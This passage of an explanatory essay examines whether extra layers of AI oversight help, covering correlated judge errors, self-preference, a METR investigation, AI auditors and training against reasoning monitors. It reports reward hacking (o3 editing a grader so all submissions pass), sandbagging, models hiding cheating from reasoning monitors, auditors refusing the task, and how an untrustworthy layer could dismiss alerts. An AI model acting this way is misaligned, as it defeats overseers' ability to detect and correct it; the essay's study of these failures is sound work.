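Researchers have run complete chains in a simpler setting, where each model teaches the next and none tries to cheat. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes an early test with models from the GPT-4 family, in which a weak model labelled examples and a stronger model learned from them, then labelled examples for the next. On chess puzzles, three small steps worked better than one large one, especially for the largest models. On language tasks, preliminary experiments showed only small gains, and there were none in predicting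 which chatbot answers people prefer. The paper concludes that simple chains can help in some settings, but that aligning models far more capable than their supervisors will take more than that.

A plausible reason for the difference is that in chess, the strong model recovered less of its potential as the gap between teacher and student grew, while in the other two tasks it did not. Dividing the gap into smaller steps therefore helped in chess but had little benefit in the other tasks. In the chain model, too, an extra step is worthwhile only if narrowing the gap makes each step sufficiently more reliable.

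*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) measured deception as well as accuracy. Putting one intermediate model between a weak supervisor and the final model, Mistral 7B, improved performance and consistently lowered a deception score. *Super(ficial)-alignment* suggests that the intermediate model knew about some cases that the weak supervisor didn't, which left the final model fewer cases in which it could deceive its supervisor.

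A more recent and larger test had the opposite result. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, started with a small mathematics model of 0.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. This model trained a larger student by scoring its answers, and that student then taught a still larger one. The longest chain ended at 14 billion parameters. In all eight chains, the final student did slightly worse than when the smallest model taught it directly.

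| Final student | Best score when taught directly, % | Best score at the end of a chain, % |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | 72.7 | 70.0 to 71.3 |
| 14 billion parameters | 77.7 | 76.8 |

These figures are for one of Bao and colleagues' two training methods, and the other gave the same pattern. The differences are small, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. More surprisingly, the intermediate teachers were better at mathematics than the original teacher. The second model in the chain scored 53.0% and the original teacher 39.8%, yet the original produced the better student. Bao and colleagues suggest that each round of teaching may pass on only part of what the first model learned.

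None of this shows how well a guard would do against a system trying to get past it. But it is a reason to doubt that a more capable intermediate system must be a better overseer, which is the assumption that makes extra steps attractive.

### Does passing a check make a system trustworthy?

In the chain model, a system that loses to its guard becomes the next guard, and everyone trusts it completely. In the games, however, a guard that finds a hidden backdoor has discovered that the system is hostile, which is a good reason not to make it a guard. Before the system could oversee anything, developers would have to change whatever made it hostile and confirm that the change had worked. The games measure detection but not these two steps.

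Even a small chance that a promoted guard is secretly untrustworthy can change the best number of steps. In the example with a domain gap of 300, the two-step chain succeeds 18.4% of the time and direct oversight 15.1%. If an untrustworthy guard lets the target through, the two-step chain does worse than direct oversight once that chance exceeds about 18%.

A system may also be trustworthy when it passes its check and still produce successors that are not. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that aligned models with no apparent safety problems can gradually become misaligned when they learn, over several rounds, from their own safe outputs. The experiments cover two families of models, with up to 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear how general the effect is. But a chain can fail this way even if the check on the first system was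 correct.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* considers an extreme theoretical case of this worry, in which each supervisor can modify itself. No general procedure can then determine whether a supervisor's verdicts will stay the same after its next modification. The paper applies this argument to iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. The argument rules out only a method that works for every possible supervisor, so developers might still be able to verify a particular one or prevent it from modifying itself.

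Both 2018 proposals depend less on complete trust, because a person takes part at every step and can, at least in principle, notice when an assistant's help is poor. But as Leike and colleagues point out, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation each time and relies more on the agents. A longer chain therefore leaves the person with the least independent evidence at the top, where the systems are most capable.

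## Do extra layers catch new errors or miss the same ones?

Adding a layer to a stack of overseers should make it safer, unlike adding a step to a chain, which creates another place to fail. How much safer depends on whether the new layer catches errors the others miss.

If three layers each miss 10% of bad cases and their misses are independent, only 0.1% get through, as in the earlier example. Suppose instead that 5% of bad cases get past every layer, perhaps because the fault depends on a file that none of the reviewers can open. If each layer still misses 10% in total and the rest of its misses are independent, about 5% of bad cases get through all three.

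| Layers | Bad cases missed if misses are independent | Bad cases missed if 5% defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.001% |

With a shared blind spot of this size, no number of layers gets the miss rate below 5%. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because every layer misses 10% either way. A company has to test the second layer on the cases the first one missed. The second layer misses 10% of those if the layers are independent, and 53% if they share the blind spot. With the shared blind spot, a third layer misses 95% of what gets past the first two.

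At that point, a different kind of layer helps much more than another of the same kind. Suppose the company adds automated tests that miss 40% of bad cases, four times as many as a reviewer does, but whose misses are unrelated to the reviewers'. The tests cut the share of bad cases that gets through from 5.3% to 2.1%, whereas a third reviewer would cut it only to 5.01%. Even a check that catches one bad case in twenty would do about as well as the third reviewer, as long as it is just as likely to catch the cases that reviewers can't. These figures ignore false alarms, which each new layer may add to.

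### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, an idea from 1978. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. With three versions, the vote is right as long as no two fail on the same input. The method relies on teams that work independently also failing independently.

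Knight and Leveson ran the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program, and each version was run on a million test cases. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that the versions were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. A likely reason is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately can still make mistakes in the same places.

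Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds that these critics made inaccurate statements about the work. The experiment tested only whether versions fail independently. Its result against independence means that nobody can simply multiply the versions' failure rates together, but it doesn't make extra versions useless. The experiment suggests that their average benefit can be considerable, though it can't show how large the benefit will be in a particular system, which engineers need to know.

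Testing may not settle whether layers fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that has to be extremely reliable. Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 runs. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million runs, and confirming a rate that low would take about 300 million runs without a joint failure.

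Cost used to be another objection to the method, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started generating many versions from one specification. But if one model writes all the versions, they in effect share a programmer, so there is even less reason to expect them to fail independently than there was in 1986.

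### How often do language models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In another set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

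When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to make the same mistake if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. The same was true of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture.

A reviewer that would have made a mistake itself is likely to accept it in someone else's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. This is a harsh test, since the grader only compared final answers with its own and never examined the reasoning.

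The judges had more to work with in a study by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine models judged whether written answers from 39 models were right, on 8,707 questions and without an answer key. The researchers separately measured how similar each judge was to each model, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Their measure has the form

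similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

where the expected agreement depends on how accurate the two models are. Two models that are both usually right therefore don't count as similar for that reason alone.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is harmless, because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

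Across 130 models, mistakes grew more alike as accuracy rose, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding. Goel and colleagues note that they have shown a correlation between similarity and lenient judging, not that one causes the other. To show causation, they would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. They also found that strong models learned more from a weak model's labels when the two made different mistakes, so an overseer may contribute most where it differs from the system it oversees.

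### How much are nine judges worth?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent judges. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

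A majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of the items. Changing the panel's instructions made little difference to the number of independent judges it was equivalent to. Some items are ambiguous enough that people also disagree about them, so a model that differs from the majority is not always clearly mistaken.

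If any layer can block a bad case, the case gets through only when every layer misses it. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. That is close to the 5% in the invented example, though the share will vary with the task and the models.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a similar share with newer models. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. No method that selects one of the models' answers could therefore exceed 94.8% accuracy, whether it takes a vote or passes hard problems to a stronger model. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, and an error in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model. The models also solved problems rather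 than reviewing solutions, so the share of faulty solutions that all of them would accept could be quite different.

Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a larger group fails together. If three layers each miss 10% of bad cases and any two jointly miss 5.3%, as in the example with a shared blind spot, all three could jointly miss anywhere from 0.5% to 5.3%, depending on whether different pairs miss the same cases. In Chen's mathematics test, a standard statistical model fitted to every pair predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.3% of problems, less than half the actual rate. A company therefore has to run all its layers on the same cases to measure what gets past them together.

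A majority vote can also reject a correct answer that some of the models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option, so that option often won the vote. Sending a case to a person whenever any model objects would catch more errors, but people would have to examine many more cases.

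### Is another company's model different enough?

A common way to make layers more independent is to use models from different companies. This reduces correlation, but the effect on shared misses can be small, for reasons that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out. If two layers have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of bad cases that both miss is

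p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The rate at which two layers both miss a bad case is the rate expected if their errors were independent, plus the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose two layers each miss 20% of bad cases, with a correlation of 0.36. Together they miss 9.8%. If the company replaces one of them with an equally good model from another family and the correlation falls to 0.26, they miss 8.2%. But if the replacement misses 26% of bad cases by itself, the joint rate is 9.8% again.

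Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations by having pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. They used 15 openly available models and five sets of claims, and trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family. The tests did not cover cases where one model judges text that the other wrote, and errors may be more correlated there.

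Chen likewise found only slightly lower correlations between model families than within them, 0.46 compared with 0.53 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 compared with 0.40 on a harder set. Diversity did help when quality was equal, as a mixed group of models beat repeated answers from one equally good model. But a model from another company has learned from similar text by similar methods, so it is still mostly the same kind of layer. Running the code or checking a formal proof is more likely to fail for different reasons.

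Developers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Two models that accept both claims must share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written verdicts. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a confident correct verdict. A reviewer trained to be consistent will make more of its errors in this form, so the check is weakest on the consistent reviewers that developers would prefer to use.

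### Do models favour their own work?

Correlated errors let some bad work through even if the reviewer has no preference about who produced it. A reviewer that favours its own work would let more through. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested for this bias in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using requirements that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test. Twelve models judged their own work and one another's. The researchers measured how often a judge wrongly marked failed requirements as met, then divided its rate for its own work by its rate for work from unrelated models.

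On a coding benchmark, this ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for gpt-oss-120b and 20 for GPT-5. Most other judges also favoured themselves. GPT-5's ratio is less alarming given that it judged 97% of all requirements correctly, and a ratio of 20 means it passed at most about 5% of unrelated models' failures. But it was much less reliable on its own code, which is what it would review if a company used it to both write and review code. On a benchmark of simpler instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two were statistically significant.

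Some of this may not be favouritism. A model that misreads a task while writing code is likely to misread it again while reviewing. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. Harmful preference persisted mainly on questions where the judge itself did the task badly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared how judges voted on their own answers and on another model's answers to questions the judges had failed. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, but these accounted for about 90% of the total preference measured.

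In tests with medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of this bias. The judges seem to favour the kind of answer they would give, whoever they think wrote it.

If that preference extends to other models' writing, changing the judge won't remove it either. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined data from an earlier study of bias between AI systems and found a general preference for model-written text, but detected no extra preference for a model's own text. Whether self-preference appears may therefore depend on the task and how researchers measure it.

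Other remedies have had partial success. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that longer reasoning before a verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Pombal and colleagues found no such benefit on their benchmark of simple instructions. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias on that benchmark but did not eliminate it. Including good judges helped more than including different families, which fits the finding that accuracy matters at least as much as diversity.

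### AI agents reviewing 1,300 transcripts

Most of these experiments use short questions with known answers, but similar problems arose in a large review without an answer key. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study a security incident involving OpenAI's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the team found and how far it could trust its own analysis.

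The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for them to read, so they delegated most of the work to analysis agents running OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed several levels of subagents. The investigation used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much for the investigators to check thoroughly.

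METR reports that the analysis agents would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an analysis agent summarised an episode without making clear that the behaviour was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it replied that the first one may have overstated how concerning the behaviour was. The second agent shared the first one's tendency to excuse what it read, so its review moved further from the investigators' own judgement. METR saw no specific evidence that either agent had understated the problem on purpose.

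Analysis agents also made plainer errors. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Some of these mistakes went unnoticed for a while. The team also used the model to search every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour. One search for altered records found 96 transcripts but missed several cases the investigators already knew about.

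The investigators read selected passages themselves and checked as many of the agents' claims as they could. This was slow, because a short excerpt rarely made sense without a lot of context. They had more success with questions that allowed a comparison against separate records:

- To find out whether they had all the relevant transcripts, they drew 100 messages at random from a separate log and had an agent look for the transcript in which each originated. It found the exact action for 93 of them and a likely author for six more.
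- To test their estimated times for events, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. This test favoured stretches with many known times, and a few estimates elsewhere were off by hours.
- They also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, which confirmed that the estimates were usually accurate to within minutes.

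The team ran an earlier version of the message check when it had only about 285 transcripts. Of 15 sampled messages related to the incident, it could trace just three to a transcript, which suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity, and then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. More agents reading the original 285 would have missed the same activity, no matter how different their models were.

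None of these checks could show whether the agents' interpretations were fair. METR expects that errors remain and warns that the agents' choice of examples may have made the behaviour look more innocent or more impressive than it was. The team also could not rule out that some transcripts contained subtler alterations than the ones it found.

It also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied or deliberately given a misleading picture. About 10% of the main set of transcripts came from agents running that same model. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have detected them.

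Better instructions reduced some of the problems. METR believes a competent person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but no team of people could have covered that much material in six days. Using analysis agents from another company would have removed the direct overlap between reviewer and reviewed. Those agents might still have favored whichever agent they were reading about, so the team would have needed to test them on episodes that people had already judged.

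## How can another layer make a system less safe?

An extra layer of oversight can let more bad work through if it dismisses real alerts, hides them among false ones, or leads everyone else to work less carefully. If either reviewer can block a change, adding a second with the same blind spots as the first wastes money but doesn't by itself let more bad work through.

### Adding alerts and clearing them

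Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well AI auditors find misbehaviour in agents' logs. They used a collection from METR in which human reviewers had labelled cases of reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) and sandbagging (hiding ability). In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system to solve a programming contest problem. The model found that it shared a software library with the grader, and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. All the auditors flagged this case.

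At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Catching more meant raising more false alarms. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning, so the detection rate could be quite different for a model that hides its ability unprompted. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the auditing.

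A 5% false-alarm rate produces mostly false alerts in a live system, where nearly every action the auditor reads is harmless. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 1,000 are bad. An auditor that catches 80% of the bad ones raises 800 real alerts, but it also raises 49,950 false ones from the 999,000 good actions, so only about one alert in 63 is real.

The company could add a layer that re-examines the alerts, keeping 90% of the real ones and clearing 90% of the false ones. That leaves 5,715 alerts, of which about one in eight (720) are real. But the new layer also clears 80 real alerts, which raises the miss rate from 20% to 28%.

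Alternatively, the new layer could check every action the auditor didn't flag and add its own alerts. If it is as good as the auditor and its errors are independent, it catches 160 of the 200 bad actions the auditor missed, which lowers the miss rate to 4%. It also adds more than 47,000 false alerts.

| Arrangement | Real alerts | False alerts | Miss rate | Bad actions that people find if they can read 6,000 alerts |
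|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 800 | 49,950 | 20% | 95 |
| Auditor and a layer that clears alerts | 720 | 4,995 | 28% | 720 |
| Auditor and a layer that adds alerts | 960 | about 97,400 | 4% | 59 |

The last column assumes that people pick alerts at random when there are too many to read. People find more than seven times as many bad actions with the clearing layer as with the auditor alone, even though that layer has the worst miss rate. With the adding layer, which has the best miss rate, they find fewer than with the auditor alone. If each alert blocks an action automatically, the adding layer stops the most bad actions but also blocks nearly 10% of the good ones. Real auditors can also rank their alerts by how suspicious they are, so too many alerts may do less harm than they do here.

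Layers that clear alerts also have diminishing returns. The first removes 562 false alerts for every real one it loses. A second layer of the same quality, checking the remaining alerts, removes 62 for every real one it loses and raises the miss rate to 35%. A third removes about seven per real one. If the layers make the same mistakes, the later ones remove even fewer.

All of this assumes honest errors. An agent that is trying to get something past its overseers benefits from a clearing layer, because it can succeed either by escaping the auditor's notice or by getting the auditor's alert dismissed. With an adding layer, it has to fool both the auditor and the added layer. A clearing layer is also more dangerous if the layer itself is untrustworthy, because it can dismiss every real alert. The worst an untrustworthy adding layer can do is overwhelm people with false ones.

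As a safeguard, the upper layer can sort alerts by urgency without deleting any. People can also reread a sample of the cleared alerts, but this is a weak check on rare events. The layer in the example cleared about 45,000 alerts, 80 of them real, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one real alert on average, and often none.

Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are not yet suitable where catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Even estimating this is hard when misbehaviour is rare. If the auditor's false-alarm rate were actually 4.9%, it would raise 49,751 alerts in the example. A company that believed the rate was 5% would expect 50,000 alerts from a million good actions, so it would conclude that nothing was wrong.

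### What gets lost between agents

A layer that relies on another layer's report can miss what the report leaves out. Multi-agent systems, where several language models divide up a task and send each other messages, lose information in a similar way.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent systems into 14 kinds. Cases where one agent withheld information that another needed made up 0.85% of the failures. Missing or incomplete verification accounted for 8.2%, and incorrect verification for 9.1%. The models date from the time of GPT-4o, so these shares may have changed.

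People who favour more layers can cite the same study. Systems with a verifier failed less often than those without one, and adding a single high-level check to one system improved its success by 15.6%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) also draws on these failures to argue for making systems reliable through redundancy and consensus instead of better individual agents.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a more controlled comparison. They tested nine models on six kinds of task, giving single agents and teams the same tools and a matched computing budget. In one type of team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In another, a central coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. The table gives the change in average success compared with a single agent.

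| Task | Separate agents, no check | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1% |
| Software engineering | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −50% |

The coordinator did better than unchecked agents in five of the six tasks, which supports having a central check once a company has decided to use a team. But a single agent did better than the coordinated team in four of the six, though two of those differences were small. The software and command-line results come from only 20 problems per arrangement. A coordinator both divides the work and checks it, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of checking from the harm from dividing the work.

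The Minecraft task shows how dividing the work can do harm. A single agent built a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the wall. In a coordinated team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third was left to do the crafting. The team used up its budget on messages. A single agent keeps its whole history in one place, but a team has to compress that history into messages. Kim and colleagues regard some loss of information as unavoidable when this happens. Teams did well at financial analysis because agents could study filings, news and operations separately.

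They also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams without a check and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Once the researchers allowed for a system's other properties, this measure of error growth no longer predicted how well the system performed.

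*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a single error in the instructions of the first agent in a team and tracked how it spread. When agents worked in a chain, the error spread one step at a time. An agent that heard from several others was more likely to adopt the error, because repeated mentions added up. If each mention independently has a 30% chance of convincing an agent, three mentions have a 66% chance, even if all three come from the same original mistake. An upper layer that reads three reports based on one faulty file could treat them as three pieces of evidence. It can avoid this if it can see where each report got its information.

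### When somebody else is checking

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards could make the sites less secure. An added guard might be an insider who helps thieves. Guards may become less careful when they can count on each other, and managers who feel safer may take bigger risks. All three problems can arise with layers of AI oversight.

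If each guard has a 1% chance of being an insider, a site with ten guards has nearly a 10% chance of employing at least one insider. The danger depends on what one guard can do alone. Likewise, each extra reviewer in an AI system increases the risk of damage if it can clear alerts or edit files. A reviewer that can only object to changes can't release a harmful one.

Reviewers have to become much less careful before the lost care outweighs the benefit of another independent layer. If one careful reviewer misses 10% of faults, two careful reviewers with independent misses let only 1% through. If each relaxes and misses 30%, they let 9% through, which is slightly less than one careful reviewer would. They do worse than one careful reviewer only when each misses more than about 32%. A shared blind spot lowers this threshold. If 5% of faults defeat both reviewers however careful they are, two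 reviewers do worse than one careful reviewer when each misses more than about 27% of all faults.

Models can show something like this loss of care. In the debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic. Instructing an upper layer to reach its own verdict before it sees the lower layer's report would keep it from relying on that report, but it would then have to search the whole piece of work without the advantage of a single claim to test.

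A company can also respond to better oversight by taking more risks. Suppose a second reviewer halves the share of faulty changes that reach customers, and the company then lets its coding agent make three times as many changes. Customers now receive 50% more faults than before. The company may decide that three times as much software is worth the extra faults, and it can be right if they are ordinary bugs. But if a single fault could cause a disaster, the number of faults that reach customers matters more than the share.

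The extra confidence does the most harm when the new layer barely works. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that superficial monitoring, without meaningful validation, could make unreliable systems look more trustworthy. A company that adds such a layer has as many errors as before and less reason to look for them.

### Control lost with each rank

Economists have studied a related problem in firms. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modelled a company in which each rank carries out only part of what the rank above wants, because instructions and reports get distorted on the way. If each rank passes on a share α of its superior's intentions, the share that survives to the bottom of n ranks is

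αⁿ⁻¹.

If 90% of useful work survives each step between ranks (α = 0.9), 81% survives in a firm with three ranks, 59% in one with six and 39% in one with ten. A taller firm can employ far more people, but it pays them all in full while a smaller share of each person's work is useful, so at some point adding another rank costs more than it brings in.

van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, extended the model by letting the quality of communication between ranks change over time. On the basis of simulations, they conjecture that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable and cannot recover. That is a strong claim to rest on a simulation of firms, and it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast about AI systems.

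In Williamson's model of the firm, managers act only through the people below them. But if the top reviewer in a stack can read the code and block a change itself, nothing gets distorted on the way. The model fits much better when the top layer sees only summaries and sends its corrections down through other layers. METR's analysis agents worked this way when they managed several levels of subagents, and so did the investigators who relied on the agents' reports.

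Whether control loss limits the height of a hierarchy also depends on how supervision works. Calvo and a co-author showed that if employees can't tell when a supervisor is watching them, the number of ranks doesn't limit the size of the firm. If they can tell, it may. This is probably because unpredictable inspections give people a reason to work properly all the time, so supervisors at every rank need to inspect only rarely. An AI system that can distinguish a test from ordinary use is like an employee who can tell when the supervisor is watching, and adding layers of predictable tests would not change that.

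Better links between ranks may help too. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulated firms of three to 11 levels to compare remedies such as dual hierarchies, mentoring and stronger ties between superiors and subordinates. The closest equivalent in an AI system would be to give the top layer the raw logs as well as the summary, so that it can check the summary against them. But the top layer would then have more to read, and the lower layers were there to reduce its reading.

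### The person at the top

In many systems the last layer is a person who approves or rejects what the agents propose. More automated layers can make this person's job harder. In the example of a million actions, someone who spends two minutes on each alert needs about 1,700 hours to read all 50,750, compared with 190 hours after the clearing layer. Without that layer, a tired reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 98% of the time and would get little feedback suggesting that anything was wrong.

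Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". When agents repeatedly ask for approval, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Over time, people who no longer do the work themselves also lose the skill to judge it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when it needs help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a similar problem "oversight saturation" and notes that it can exist long before any particular failure gets through. Adding agents makes the problem worse because each one produces more for people to review.

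People may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines and autocomplete, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt they will have time, since agents are improving so quickly. They also argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often as part of a plan with many steps. Their evidence on AI agents is still early and relies partly on developers' own accounts of losing concentration. The problem is much better established in older kinds of automation, and it is hard to see why coding agents would be an exception.

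Their remedies include some extra layers. They suggest automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, and a second person for actions with serious consequences. Other remedies change the first person's task. For example:

- The reviewer records an opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all of it at once, instead of asking for approval at every step.
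- The employer enforces breaks, rotates people between tasks and has them regularly do the work without AI.
- The employer plants known errors in the agent's output. When a reviewer misses one, it is time for a break or retraining.

The employer could also track whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as many. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being a good one when people know about it. For example, a reviewer could leave each alert open for longer.

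Worn-out reviewers can also affect the next model's training. If training treats each approval as a sign of good work, the model may learn to exploit tired reviewers by producing whatever they tend to approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop but don't demonstrate it.

### Training a model against its monitor

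An automated monitor can cause a similar problem. One model can monitor another by reading its written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that this can be far more effective at detecting reward hacking than monitoring only what a model does, even when the monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it monitored. But when they put strong pressure on the model in training by penalising reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, it learned to conceal its intentions and went on cheating.

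Google did something similar by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the reasoning came to contain terms related to shortcuts 61% less often, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

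A monitor that counted those terms would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. If shortcuts rose in line with the features of the solutions, the number that the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. The penalty made writing about a shortcut less rewarding but did not stop the model from taking one.

This was a small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But Google also examined a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, and in that run the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. So the penalty probably caused the change, rather than training in general.

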